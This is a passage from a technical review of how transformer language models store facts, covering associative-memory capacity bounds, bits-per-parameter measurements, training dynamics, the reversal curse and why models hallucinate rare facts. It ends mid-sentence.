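Nichani and colleagues proved that the plain sum of outer products returns every fact correctly if d² exceeds N by a factor that grows with a power of log N. In 2026 Barnfield and colleagues found the exact limit for random keys and values. A d × d matrix that returns all N facts exists if d² is above 2N ln N (ln is the natural logarithm), but not if d² is below it. Giorlandino and colleagues independently reached the same figure by studying a simpler problem, in which each key has a separate set of wrong answers.

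The logarithm appears because the correct answer must score higher than every wrong one. Among N random scores, the highest is about √(2 ln N) times the typical size, which here is √N/d. The lookup fails when this highest score reaches 1, the score of the correct answer, so the limit is d² = 2N ln N.

The plain sum of outer products needs four times as many weights, 8N ln N, because the right answers' scores also vary. A few come out low, and to recall every fact correctly the matrix must be large enough that even these exceed the wrong answers' scores. Barnfield and colleagues showed how to avoid needing the extra weights. They set aside a small share of the d coordinates and store all the facts as a plain sum in the rest. They then find the facts whose right answer scores barely above the wrong ones, or below them, and use the reserved coordinates to raise only those answers' scores. Training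 has a similar effect. When Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices close to the limit, the right answers' scores no longer varied widely and were just above the level of the highest wrong score.

A matrix with d = 1,000 has a million weights. By these formulas it can hold about 46,000 facts, though the plain sum could store only about 13,000. Both numbers are rough at this size. Giorlandino and colleagues found that trained matrices of moderate size store more than the formula predicts, and Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise 46,000 to about 67,000.

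The classical limits and the new ones can be compared in bits, at log2(N) bits for each choice among N answers.

| Memory | What it stores | Most it can store | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron with d weights | A yes-or-no label for each key | 2d labels | 2 |
| Hopfield network with d neurons | Patterns of d yes-or-no digits | 0.14d patterns | about 0.28 |
| d × d matrix, plain sum | One of N answers for each key | N ln N = d²/8 | 0.18 |
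| d × d matrix, best possible | One of N answers for each key | N ln N = d²/2 | 0.72 |

The Hopfield figure counts each pair of equal weights once. The number of entries varies widely between these memories, but the number of bits is always a fixed multiple of the number of weights.

A weight matrix degrades gradually past its storage limit. Barnfield and colleagues studied matrices that hold a constant number of facts per weight, which is too many for the right answer to always rank first. The right answer can still rank above all but a certain fraction of the wrong ones. This could be useful in a network with many layers, where a later layer can choose among the remaining answers.

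All these counts leave out the keys and values. In the example with 46,000 facts, the keys contain 46 million numbers, 46 times as many as the matrix, and the values contain another 46 million. Nichani and colleagues justify the omission by treating the embeddings as fixed and shared by the whole network, which is reasonable when the network also uses them for many other purposes. But a network that learns its embeddings could also store facts in them, and the theory of associative memory does not cover that storage.

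### From one matrix to a transformer

In a transformer, the key usually has two parts, a subject and a relation. Nichani and colleagues designed a task in which one subject token and one relation token appear among irrelevant tokens, and the network must give the answer for that pair. They proved that a one-layer transformer can do this in two ways without error.

In one design, the attention weights store the facts. A matrix maps each subject to the sum of all the answers that involve it, and each relation to the sum of all the answers it could have. Only the right answer appears in both sums, so it gets the highest score. Chughtai and colleagues observed the same additive scheme in Pythia.

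In the other design, attention only finds the two tokens and adds their vectors, and the MLP layer maps each sum to its answer. The MLP then needs at least as many weights as there are subject-relation pairs, up to logarithmic factors. When Nichani and colleagues trained networks of many shapes, the largest number of facts a network could learn with 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total number of parameters. Within limits, they could also move parameters from the MLP to attention without losing accuracy.

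### MLP layers built to hold a given list

An MLP layer has about 2md weights, where m is the number of neurons. Because m can grow independently of d, the layer can hold more facts than a single matrix with the same d. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, the input weights are random, and each neuron's output weights are a sum over the stored facts. With enough neurons, the layer behaves like the matrix W, except that it raises the resemblance between two keys to a power. A chance resemblance of 0.1 becomes 0.01 when squared and 0.001 when cubed, but a perfect match stays at 1, so the other stored facts interfere much less.

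Their proof shows that such a layer can hold a number of facts proportional to md, up to logarithmic factors. These factors are large in practice. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues report in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that the construction is more than 100 times less efficient than ordinarily trained MLP layers. It also fails completely when the embeddings are unevenly spread, as they are in real language models.

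In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build a layer that stores any assignment of values to keys, such as Paris to France and Washington, D.C. to the USA. An encoder maps each key to a short code, and a decoder expands the code into a vector that points at the right value. Random compression keeps F values distinguishable with a code of about log F numbers. Fitting each of those numbers for all F keys takes about F parameters, so fitting the whole code takes about F log F. This is also the least any design could use if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. The layer needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction.

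Dugan and colleagues also show that the size of MLP needed to store a list of facts depends on the values. Suppose one value is the vector (1, 0) and another is (2, 0), and the MLP's output selects the value with which it has the larger dot product. The best output for selecting the first value is (−1, 0), which scores −1 with the first and −2 with the second. An output of (1, 0) would select the second, because it scores 1 and 2. Dugan and colleagues measured how much room a set of values leaves for telling them apart, which they call decodability. It predicted the required size almost perfectly, both for the layers they built and for those they trained.

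Storing a fact is also easier than storing it in a usable way. In a transformer, attention hands the MLP a slightly wrong key, because it mixes in a little of the surrounding text. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, tested this by placing MLP layers that already held a complete list of facts inside a transformer. If the right answers won only narrowly, the transformer still made mistakes, and it became reliable only once they won by a clear margin. The team then built a layer whose output is approximately the sum of the values, each weighted by the squared resemblance between its key and the input. They proved that the smallest margin is at least

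1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. The formula has the same form as the calculation for a single matrix, with 1 for the signal and a square root for the interference, but md has replaced d². With the same number of facts, the best version of this design used 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the construction by Nichani and colleagues.

Garcia and colleagues also proved that any MLP layer is exactly equal to a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, after a correction for how its neurons' activities vary together. This is not strong support for the lookup view, because it is an algebraic identity that holds just as well for a layer that has learned a general rule. The constructions are better evidence, since they show that a lookup table in an MLP layer can be nearly as compact as any store could be. Efficient storage alone therefore does not indicate hidden structure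 in the facts.

### Fitting a list with far fewer parameters

Some theorems seem to contradict these limits. Several groups have proved that a network can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of N inputs with only about √N parameters, so a million labels would need around a thousand parameters instead of hundreds of thousands.

Networks with only about √N parameters can memorise N labels if the parameters are precise enough. A single number could hold a million yes-or-no labels in its first million binary digits, and a suitably designed network could read them off one at a time. The constructions with √N parameters use a less extreme version of this, and Nichani and colleagues note that each parameter then needs at least about √N bits. For a million labels, a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each hold a million bits, which is exactly the information in the labels.

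Real networks store each weight in 32 bits or fewer, and training adjusts it in small, noisy steps that could not set its thousandth digit. Nichani and colleagues argue that these constructions cannot be learned with ordinary precision. Their own matrix needs only about log d bits per weight, because rounding the weights changes the scores very little.

### How training writes the table

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error. In the simplest case, the first step writes the whole table. If the matrix starts at zero and the training objective is to make the right answers' scores as large as possible, that step adds the outer product of every value with its key, and the sum of these products is W.

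But this assumes that the key token has already been identified. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies how a network learns to find it. Earlier analyses of training mostly assumed unlimited data and embeddings at right angles to one another, which don't interfere. This paper uses random embeddings and a finite number of examples. Each example has L tokens, and a special vector marks the one that is informative. The network must learn to attend to the marked token and map it to its label. The paper analyses three gradient steps, the first on the table, the second on attention and the third on the table again.

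They found that the conditions for successful learning depend on the product of the network's size, the number of examples and the length of the text. When texts are short, a network can learn with close to the minimum number of weights needed to store the table and close to the minimum number of examples needed to show each token at least once. Longer texts require more weights or more examples. For example, if the MLP has about d² neurons and the number of examples is near the minimum, d must be at least about L to meet their condition. A network can therefore have enough capacity for a set of facts and still fail to learn them, because the interference from packing them tightly also obscures the signal that directs attention to the relevant tokens.

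With longer training, a network learns facts in stages. Nichani and colleagues trained a simplified transformer on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers to each relation. At first it chose at random among all 32 answers, an error of 5 bits per question. The error then stayed at 3 bits for a while, because the network had learned which 8 answers suited each relation but did not yet use the subject. At this stage, a network given "the capital of France" would output the capital of a random country. The error then fell to zero.

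Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three stages in a 44-million-parameter transformer trained on invented biographies. It quickly learned how common each attribute value was, then stopped improving for a long time, and finally began to learn which person had which attributes. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

To study the plateau, researchers saved the network's attention patterns at various points in training, then trained a new network from scratch that had to use those patterns. Patterns from late in the plateau let the new network learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated it. Patterns from the very start of training were worse than untrained ones, probably because the network then attends to the words that state the kind of attribute and neglects the name. So attention seems to learn where to find the key before the MLP layers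 fill in most of the table. Until attention has learned this, the errors made at the answer don't reach the positions that hold the name, so the network has little to learn from.

On this account, a network should get through the plateau sooner if it sees some people more often than others, because it can learn where to look from a few frequent names. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed this. In one test with 128,000 people, a network trained first on a subset and then on everyone gave 95% of the attributes correctly. Another network, trained only on 83,000 of them, learned those people almost perfectly, but this came to only 63% of the attributes across the full population.

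Those networks were small and trained on artificial texts, but *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed a real language model, OLMo-7B, through 40 versions saved during training. Early on, the model relied on a few attention heads that took part in almost every prediction, and later it added heads that helped with particular relations or single answers. The share of heads that took part in recalling the test facts rose from 11% to 41%, while the MLP layers changed less. The model first answered 80% of questions about places correctly after about 100 billion tokens of text, but needed nearly 300 billion to do the same for questions about people's names. This fits the idea that general machinery develops first and specific facts are learned later. But the earliest version examined had already been trained on 20 billion tokens, so the study could have missed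 an early plateau.

### New facts and old ones

Zucchet and colleagues found that networks begin to give confident wrong answers about people they have never seen at the same time as they begin to recall facts about the people in their training data, though they are somewhat less confident about the unseen people. The matrix calculation suggests why both the wrong answers and the lower confidence could occur. An unknown key always produces some highest score, which is lower than a real answer's score, but the gap shrinks as the table fills.

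This causes problems when the network is trained on new people. Zucchet and colleagues took a network that had learned facts about 64,000 people, then trained it only on new ones. Within a few hundred steps it had lost many of the original facts and had learned very little about the new people. Mixing some of the old biographies into the training data helped it recover, but did not prevent the initial loss.

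The model's attention patterns barely changed during this, which suggested that the loss came from the MLP layers. To check, the researchers trained a single MLP layer, without attention, on 8,192 random keys, each with one of 30 answers. When they then trained it on new pairs, it also rapidly lost the original ones.

The plain sum of outer products would not behave like this, since adding a thousand facts to 8,192 would raise the interference by only about 6%. Gradient descent behaves differently because the network initially gives high probability to wrong answers about each new person. The first steps therefore make large corrections to weights that the old facts share, and nothing in the new data counteracts the damage. The results of Giorlandino and colleagues suggest another possible reason. In a nearly full matrix, training leaves each right answer scoring only slightly higher than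 its strongest competitor, so small changes to the weights could make many answers wrong. Nobody has shown that this happens in the networks that Zucchet and colleagues studied.

Further training on people already in the network's training data did not cause the same collapse. In one test, the network recalled attributes well for 8,000 frequently mentioned people and got about half of the attributes right for 120,000 others. Extra training on the 120,000 raised accuracy for that group to nearly 70%.

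### Facts that work in only one direction

An outer product stores a fact in only one direction. Multiplying v kᵀ by k returns v, but multiplying it by the embedding of the answer produces only interference rather than the subject, because that embedding doesn't match any stored key.

This is the pattern of the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues named and demonstrated in language models in 2023. They trained models on invented facts, such as a fictional composer's name followed by the title of a work. When given the title, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. In a test on real facts, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. The test on invented facts is better controlled, because texts about celebrities mention the parents far less often than the children.

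Despite the reversal curse, a matrix that returns the answer for each subject also determines the subject for each answer, as long as every subject has a different answer. Multiplying from the other side, with vᵀW in place of Wk, gives back the key plus some noise. Bart Kosko's bidirectional associative memory of 1988 works this way. A transformer has no such operation, since it always multiplies its weights in the same direction. To answer the reverse question, it needs a second entry, k vᵀ, which takes up as much room as a new fact. Training adds this entry only if the text also states the fact the other way round.

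## How many bits of fact a parameter can hold

The formulas for a single weight matrix are a poor guide to how much a whole transformer can store, because they leave out the embeddings, treat attention and MLP layers separately, and mostly ignore whether training can find the best weights. To measure what transformers store in practice, researchers train many networks of different sizes on data with a known number of bits and work out how many of those bits each network has stored. They then divide the stored bits by the number of parameters to get bits per parameter.

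### Counting bits when some answers are wrong

Allen-Zhu and Li made this measurement with their invented biographies. Each time a person came up in training, a program wrote a new biography, choosing one of 50 sentence patterns for each attribute and putting the sentences in random order. Even when a person came up 1,000 times, the same paragraph almost never appeared twice. The networks were versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters, trained only on these biographies, for populations ranging from 10,000 to 10 million people.

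A network near its limit gets some facts wrong and is unsure of others, so its capacity isn't simply the number of facts it was shown. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a bound that gives partial credit. Suppose a fact is a choice among T equally likely options, and the network gives the right one a probability of q. The fact then counts as

log2(T × q)

bits. There are 200 possible birth cities, so a network that is certain of the right city gets 7.6 bits. One that gives it a probability of one half gets 6.6 bits, and one that spreads its guess evenly over all 200 gets none. The proof extends the counting argument for stores that never err to networks that are only partly right. Any one setting of the weights can do well on only a limited number of populations.

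For N people, leaving out small terms, the bound is

log2(number of weight settings) ≥ N × log2(N₀ / eᵃ) + N × log2(S / eᵇ)

N₀ is the number of names the program could have drawn (400 × 400 × 1,000, or 160 million), and S is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The network's average loss is a on a person's name and b on that person's attributes. Roughly, eᵃ is the number of names that the network's predictions leave possible, and eᵇ is the number of attribute combinations they leave possible. Dividing the right-hand side by the number of parameters gives the bits per parameter.

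The first term counts the bits needed to learn which people exist. Even a perfect network can't predict whose biography comes next, but it can narrow 160 million possible names down to the N people in the population, which accounts for log2(160 million / N) bits per person. The bound holds on average over random populations but not for a single fixed one, because a designer could build that population into the network's structure and need no weights.

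### Two bits after a thousand exposures

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter at every size, and no network stored more than 2.3. When the biographies contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, the networks learned nearly all of them. Depth and width made little difference, though single-layer networks did slightly worse. In another data set, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the attributes with arbitrary ID codes. They varied the number of codes per person from 1 to 50 and the number of options for each part of a code from 10 to 10,000, and the best networks again stored at least 2 bits per parameter.

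At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 100 million parameters can store 200 million bits. Each person takes 47.6 bits for the attributes and about 5.4 for the name, or about 53 in all, so the network can hold about 3.8 million people. At 1.8 bits per parameter, where nearly every answer is right, it can hold about 3.4 million.

To check that the networks could use these facts outside the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned each network on questions such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people, then asked the same kinds of question about the other half. The networks answered nearly as accurately as they completed the original biographies. Only networks right at the capacity limit lost some accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

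With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, the 100-million-parameter network would store facts about roughly 1.85 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the same applies to rare facts, which may appear only a hundred times in all of a model's training.

They also predicted that a fully trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. The model's capacity, 14 billion bits, comes from the measurements, but the amount of knowledge in the texts is much less certain. They estimate that the texts contain about 20.5 billion words and believe, without having measured it, that those words hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

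### Precision, architecture and junk

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks with 16-bit arithmetic and then rounded the finished weights. Rounding to 8 bits (int8) left the capacity unchanged at about 2 bits per parameter, even in networks that were already full. Rounding to 4 bits (int4) cut it to about 0.7. An 8-bit weight can hold at most 8 bits, so the int8 networks reach about a quarter of the theoretical maximum. The 4-bit result shows that a weight can need more bits of precision than it stores in information, at least when it is rounded after training.

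After 1,000 exposures, networks based on the open models LLaMA and Mistral stored about as much per parameter as GPT-2, and so did GPT-2 with its MLP layers removed. Attention weights can therefore hold facts as well as MLP weights can, which fits the two designs that Nichani and colleagues later worked out in theory. After only 100 exposures, LLaMA stored 1.3 times less than GPT-2, mainly because its gated MLP layers, which multiply two sets of neuron outputs together, are harder to train. Networks without MLP layers stored at least 1.5 times less than GPT-2.

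Many recent models use a mixture of experts, which replaces each MLP layer with several alternative ones and sends each token to only one or two of them. A network with 32 experts uses about 9% of its parameters on any one token. Counting all the experts, its capacity per parameter was still only 1.3 times lower than GPT-2's after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 times lower after 100, so networks can evidently store facts in weights they seldom use.

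Junk data did far more damage than any of these changes. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies of the people they wanted the network to learn with biographies drawn from 100 million other people, which made up seven-eighths of the training text. Each of these other people appeared less than once on average, so the network could learn almost nothing about them. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, it had stored about one-twentieth as many of them as a network trained without junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, it had stored fewer than the clean network had after 100, by a factor of 1.3.

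The junk text did harm because it was varied, since junk about only 1,000 people, repeated over and over, did none. Starting every useful biography with the same special token cut the 20-fold loss to 2-fold, and with 300 exposures the loss disappeared. The network had learned by itself that text with this token was worth storing, much as it might learn to favour pages that begin with "wikipedia.org". The figure of 2 bits per parameter is therefore a ceiling for clean, often-repeated facts, and a model trained on ordinary web text could hold much less.

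### Memorisation as compression

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, started from a different problem, which is that a model can produce a text without having stored it. A model can correctly answer "What is 2 to the power of 100?" without having seen the question, and it can write "cat" a thousand times if the prompt tells it to. A common test would count both outputs as memorised, because it counts any text that a model can be made to produce.

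Morris and colleagues measured compression instead. Anyone who has a model that predicts text can use it to encode that text in fewer bits. If the model gives a text a probability of p, the code takes about −log2(p) bits, so a text that the model expects has a short code. The memorised part is the saving compared with a reference model that knows the general patterns but not this particular text:

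memorised bits = (code length with the reference model) − (code length with the trained model)

Because arithmetic is a general pattern, a good reference model also encodes the correct power of 2 in few bits. Little of the saving therefore counts as memorisation.

One study measured capacity by training networks on random data, which has no general patterns to learn. Each training example was a string of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704, and even the best possible reference model needs all 704 to encode it. If a trained network can encode the string in 100 bits, the other 604 must be in its weights. The study trained GPT-2-style networks, most of them with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, for a million steps each, on data sets of increasing size.

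The networks memorised small data sets completely. As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the number of memorised bits rose to a plateau and stayed there. The plateau was nearly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, with individual networks ranging from 2.9 to 3.9. Morris and colleagues also used the 3.6-bit figure to predict how much a network would store when they changed the length of the strings or the size of the token list, with an average error below 2%.

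Doubling the training precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra digits in each weight stored nothing. This agrees with the int8 result and is further evidence that ordinary training does not produce anything like the constructions that pack facts into very precise numbers.

### When text exceeds the capacity

Morris and colleagues then repeated the test on English web text. Here the network can generalise as well as memorise, because what it learns from one sentence helps it predict others. They removed duplicate passages and compared each network with a larger reference model trained on much more text.

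The amount memorised first rose with the size of the training set, as it had for random strings, then began to fall near the network's capacity. The loss on unseen text also worsened as the training set approached that capacity, then improved quickly beyond it. This rise and fall in loss is known as double descent, and earlier studies had observed it without being able to determine how much information the data or the network held. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can store each passage separately, while a network without it has to use patterns that many passages share. They call this change grokking, though the term usually means a delayed change during training on a fixed set of data, and here the amount of data varies.

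Some passages stayed memorised even in a network trained far past its capacity. Nearly all of the twenty most memorised were partly or wholly in languages other than English, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, and the network could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. Japanese has as many regularities as English, but a network trained on very little Japanese has probably not learned them, so it must store a Japanese sentence almost as if it were random. Whether a text is compressible, like whether a fact is atomic, therefore depends on what else the network has learned.

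At this capacity, a large model can keep very little of an average sentence. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. A birth date takes 16 bits, so storing one uses thousands of times the average capacity per token.

### Why one figure is nearly twice the other

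The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter may come partly from what the networks had to store. Both studies calculate stored bits from the network's probabilities, so the arithmetic doesn't explain it. A network trained on random strings only has to continue each string exactly as it saw it, and every token counts towards the total. A network trained on biographies has to find the person's name in a sentence it has never read and attach the right value to it. Only the names and values count, so anything the network learns about English takes up parameters without adding to the total.

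This probably explains only part of the gap. The biographies use just 300 sentence patterns, which take up almost none of a large network's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried giving each person one fixed biography, which the network could learn word for word like a random string. The capacity fell slightly instead of rising towards 3.6, because the network used some of its parameters to memorise which sentences went with which person.

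Training time is the better-supported reason. One of Morris and colleagues' networks has 6.9 million parameters and can hold about 36,000 random strings. Over a million training steps with 2,048 strings in each, each of those strings would have appeared about 57,000 times. The biography networks were trained on each fact at most 1,000 times, and their capacity doubled between 100 and 1,000 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that more training would probably not help, but they did not train for longer to check. Neither team trained on biographies for tens of thousands of exposures, which would settle the question.

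Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how training time affects the memorisation of random strings. Their network of 2.2 million parameters stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By the end, each doubling of the training time added only a few per cent. This confirms the result of Morris and colleagues, but also means that any capacity figure is a lower bound that depends on when the researchers stopped training.

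### Later measurements

Several groups have since used these tests to find out what affects capacity. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied networks that pass the text through the same layers several times, and so do more computation with the same parameters. They trained networks of 1 to 40 million parameters on the biographies for 1,000 exposures. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they used their layers once or four times.

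Looping did help with other tasks, such as nested arithmetic, where a network must combine number facts it has stored. A two-layer network got 21.5% of the answers right, while a network of the same size that ran its two layers six times got 98.1%. More computation helps a network use what it has stored, but doesn't let it store more.

In 2025 Allen-Zhu reused the biography test to compare new designs, limiting training to 100 exposures because the differences mostly vanish with longer training. Adding Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, raised the capacity of LLaMA-style networks by 10 to 15%. Linear models, which compress the text read so far into a fixed-size memory, stored about 40% more than transformers. A mixture of 32 experts sometimes learned only a tenth as much as an ordinary network, a much larger loss than the factor of 1.5 in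 the 2024 study. Allen-Zhu interprets all these figures as differences in how fast networks learn, not as limits on what they could eventually hold.

Tan and colleagues mainly studied LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At the same size, adapters on the MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, against 2.03 for adapters on the attention layers. This seems to conflict with the finding that networks without MLP layers lose no capacity. However, the attention adapters were still improving faster when training stopped, so part of the difference may again come from learning speed.

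Tan and colleagues also attached an adapter to a frozen network with random weights. At first it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the frozen network's output scores were too small to make any token likely. After they added one trainable number that scaled up the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on a network trained on real text (2.96). So an adapter doesn't need meaningful features underneath it to store arbitrary strings. This agrees with the theory of associative memory, in which random embeddings are enough.

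A network can fail to learn a fact even when it is far from its storage limit. Tan and colleagues hid 36 random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, among ordinary training examples for an adapter with 2.2 million parameters. The numbers totalled less than 1,000 bits, so capacity was no obstacle. After three passes through the training set, the adapter had stored only 4.5 bits of a number that occurred once in the set, 18.9 bits of one that occurred four times and 23.8 bits of one that occurred sixteen times.

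*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports the lowest of the recent figures, 0.78 bits per parameter. It applied the method of Morris and colleagues to examples with random labels, and again found that the amount stored rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters. This proportional growth seems to carry over from one task to another better than the number of bits per parameter does.

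| Study | What the network stored | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 100 exposures | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Biographies, with and without looping | 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 1 million steps | about 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, all weights trained | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
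| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, adapters on a small model | 256,000 steps | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | not comparable | 0.78 |

Li needs a single conversion rate between facts and parameters, and so combines the results for biographies and random strings into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

### Whether the embeddings count

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that capacity does not grow in proportion to size. They trained one-layer transformers on random triples of subject, relation and object, and searched for the smallest width d at which a network could recall every fact. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures and retuned the training settings by automated search. Across eleven data sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number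 of facts. A statistical test rejected every other form of growth they tried.

Such a network has 12d² + 15d attention and MLP weights. If d grows with log N, the number of weights grows only with the square of log N, far more slowly than the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues attribute earlier results to short training and poor tuning. In 2024, for example, Lu and colleagues found roughly linear growth after 50 to 200 passes over the data, although their own analysis suggested that recall kept improving up to about 1,000 passes.

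But this count leaves out the embeddings. Every subject and object in these data sets has its own token, so the embedding table grows with the number of facts. The other weights can't hold all the facts. At a width of 32, for instance, there are 12,768 other weights, which could hold at most about 409,000 bits even if all 32 bits of each weight were useful. If each of 49,920 facts were a choice among 1,000 objects, the facts would take nearly 500,000 bits, so some of that information would have to be in the embeddings.

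Counting the embeddings changes the conclusion. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to N and the width in proportion to log N, the embedding table grows in proportion to N log N. So does the information in the facts, since there are N of them and each is a choice among a number of objects that also grows with N. The whole network therefore stores a roughly constant number of bits per parameter, as in the earlier studies. Those studies used a fixed list of tokens (3,275 for the biographies and 2,048 for the random strings), so adding facts could not add embeddings.

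The result still shows that a trained network can store most of its facts in the embeddings if each subject has its own. Basareh and colleagues also found that the networks could store more when the facts had some regularity, such as a relation that always held in both directions. Adding layers increased capacity less than proportionally. At a width of 8, the number of facts grew as roughly the 0.65th power of the number of layers, though networks in practical use are much wider.

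### The same count for any format

The main objection to using these measurements to explain how networks store facts is that they show how much a network has stored, but not in what form. Capacity that grows in proportion to the number of parameters is not evidence for a lookup table in particular, although a table would produce that growth because it needs one more entry for each new fact. Random facts can't be compressed, so if each parameter holds a limited number of bits, every efficient storage format needs parameters in proportion to the facts' total information.

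The measured capacities don't show how a network stores facts either. Two bits per parameter equals the limit that Cover and Gardner found for a single neuron storing yes-or-no labels. But that limit doesn't apply to a network of many layers, and the networks trained on random strings stored well over two bits per parameter, so the match doesn't show that a transformer is simply a large collection of such neurons. Neither Allen-Zhu and Li nor Morris and colleagues derived their figure from a theory of how the weights hold the data.

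A high number of bits per parameter rules out very wasteful storage formats. At 2 bits per parameter, a birth date takes up the equivalent of eight parameters. A single neuron in the smallest standard GPT-2 has 1,536 input and output weights, so a network this full can't give each fact its own neuron, and the facts must share weights. They could be stored as overlapping entries in an associative memory, or in some more organised way.

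Allen-Zhu and Li reported one hint about how knowledge is arranged in networks near the capacity limit. Removing the last layer destroyed much more than that layer's share of the knowledge, and they compared the storage to "a safe with combination locks". They left the experiment out of the paper. Its result would also be hard to interpret, because a table whose answers are sums over several layers would fail in the same way if one layer were missing.

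Experiments with fixed biographies show most clearly that you can tell little about the form in which a network stores facts from the number of bits it holds per parameter. Networks that saw each person described in only one wording stored nearly as many bits per parameter as networks that saw many wordings, but the single-wording networks' facts were almost useless outside the original text. An earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks trained this way could answer almost no questions about people whose biographies they could recite.

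Counting the bits a network stores also doesn't show whether it stores facts as a lookup table or as a geometry. Suppose one network keeps a list of birth dates, and another places each person at one of 67,200 positions along a line, in order of birth. In the second network, people born in the same week are close together, and anyone who could read the positions could tell who is older. The list doesn't arrange people by age. But both networks need about 16 bits per person, because picking one of 67,200 positions takes as many bits as writing down one of 67,200 dates.

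## What rare facts reveal about a model's size

Because stored facts take up parameters in any format, outsiders could estimate a model's minimum size from the facts it can recall. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their main models secret, and outsiders usually estimate them from price and speed, which also depend on hardware and profit margins. In April 2026 Li proposed testing the models on increasingly obscure facts instead. This works only if models of the same size store roughly the same facts, so the method depends on how training determines which facts a network stores.

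### Why networks learn common facts first

Suppose a fact takes b bits to store and the training text states it f times. Storing it reduces the network's prediction error by about b bits each time, or f × b bits in total, so each bit of capacity removes about f bits of error. A network that can't store everything therefore does best to store the most frequent facts first. Training doesn't find this optimum exactly, but it also favours frequent facts, because each exposure changes the weights only a little and rare facts get few exposures.

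Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect in real models. They searched the training data for documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "Where was Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, since only about 60% of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained relevant information.

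People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. To test the effect directly, Kandpal and colleagues deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text, and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents. It changed little on questions that had had few, because the original model had also got most of those wrong.

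On questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy.

A model's recall of a fact depends on how often the text states that fact, not on how famous its subject is. Li compared questions that asked for the name of a place or institution with questions that asked for its founding year. For the most obscure subjects, models got 30% of the names and 26% of the years right. For the best-known ones, they got 73% of the names but only 47% of the years. Thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Citation counts also only partly predicted whether models could identify a computer scientist (a rank correlation of 0.575). Models recognised some little-cited researchers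 because their names were attached to popular software.

### Why models make up birthdays

More parameters can't help a model recall a fact that its training text never stated. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) work out how often a model will give a wrong answer instead.

The argument starts from Alan Turing's rule for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

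A model trained only to predict text learns to imitate its source, so it also states birthdays at about that rate for people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess these dates, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

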